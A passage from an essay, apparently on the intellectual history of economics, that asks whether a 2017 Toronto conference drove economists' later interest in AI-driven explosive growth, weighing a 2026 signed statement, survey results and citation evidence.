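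Taken at face value, the second sentence describes extraordinary growth. Incomes in Western Europe and the United States have risen more than twentyfold since 1820, or about 1.5 percent a year. The same rise in 50 years would require growth of more than 6 percent a year. At the 3.5 percent that the median economist in the survey expected under rapid progress, total output would rise less than sixfold in 50 years, and output per person would rise even less if the population grew. But if the signatories meant only the early decades of British industrialization, when growth was slow by modern standards, the economy could exceed that growth much more easily.

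The statement also gives no probabilities, only "may" and "could", so someone who gives a transformation on this scale a 5 percent chance can sign it as honestly as someone who gives it 80 percent. Its organizers acknowledged their uncertainty, and Cunningham said, "We are driving in the fog." Acemoglu signed the statement two years after his estimate of 0.07 points a year. In the press release he said he wanted to "redirect AI" to benefit workers and society, and he didn't mention faster growth. The signatures therefore don't show that economists had abandoned their modest forecasts.

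Economists had become more willing since 2017 to treat the possibility as urgent. In Toronto, the organizers had wanted a research agenda for the next twenty years. Agrawal, one of those organizers, was now warning that society must not wait for the full transformation before changing its institutions. Korinek, by then on leave at Anthropic, thought there might be only a few years to adapt.

Their main concern was still economic. The statement mentions job losses but not people losing control of AI. Some economists in the survey raised existential risk, as one of several things that could lower GDP. Charles Jones considered a wider range of dangers in his 2026 essay, including attacks carried out with AI. The economists surveyed also supported fairly conventional policies. About 72 percent favored retraining workers for an economy with AI, 37 percent a universal basic income, and 14 percent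 a job guarantee. Supporting retraining makes sense for people who expect modest growth, but retraining would be of little use if machines did every task.

### Whether the Toronto meeting caused the later interest

Part of the case that the 2017 conference mattered is that it brought together several people who later led the discussion. Agrawal helped to organize it, and Brynjolfsson and Korinek spoke there. These three wrote the introduction to the proceedings of the Stanford conference and were among the four organizers of the 2026 statement. According to The Decoder, the statement's signers included Stiglitz, who had presented with Korinek in Toronto, and Cowen, who had discussed their paper.

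The conference also prompted the chapter, or at least shaped it, and later work clearly built on it. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues generalized its threshold for explosive growth. Jones and Tonetti used its model of automation to produce estimates for the American economy, and Benjamin Jones used the same kind of weak-link model to study individual laboratories. Each of these papers took up a specific idea from the chapter, which is better evidence of influence than a shared topic.

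Aghion and the two Joneses later took different approaches to AI and growth. Both Joneses kept studying AI that might transform growth, though each came to put more weight on bottlenecks. Aghion's best-known later contribution was his forecast with Bunel, which was much closer to ordinary growth economics. The three economists' later papers show little sign that writing about singularities had persuaded them that one was near.

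There is also good evidence against giving the meeting too much credit. Nordhaus had circulated his paper on the singularity in 2015, and Acemoglu and Restrepo had published their model of automation in 2016, so some economists were already working on these questions. More tellingly, interest did not grow soon after the Toronto meeting. In early 2023 Trammell could still find no economics publication that took explosive growth as seriously as a chapter drafted in 2017. The conference devoted to transformative AI, the large survey and the statement all came after ChatGPT, within about a year of one another. That timing suggests that economists became interested mainly because of progress in AI.

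Counting citations wouldn't settle how open economists have been to explosive growth, because they cite the chapter for many reasons. Karger and colleagues, for example, cite it in a sentence about whether new technology reduces employment, not about singularities. A high count could also just reflect the rising number of papers on AI.

If the conference had never taken place, economists would almost certainly still have turned to transformative AI once ordinary people were using chatbots at work. They would have had Nordhaus's tests and Zeira's model, and someone would probably soon have combined automation with weak links. But they would have had to work out how much automation an explosion requires while AI companies were already automating their own research.
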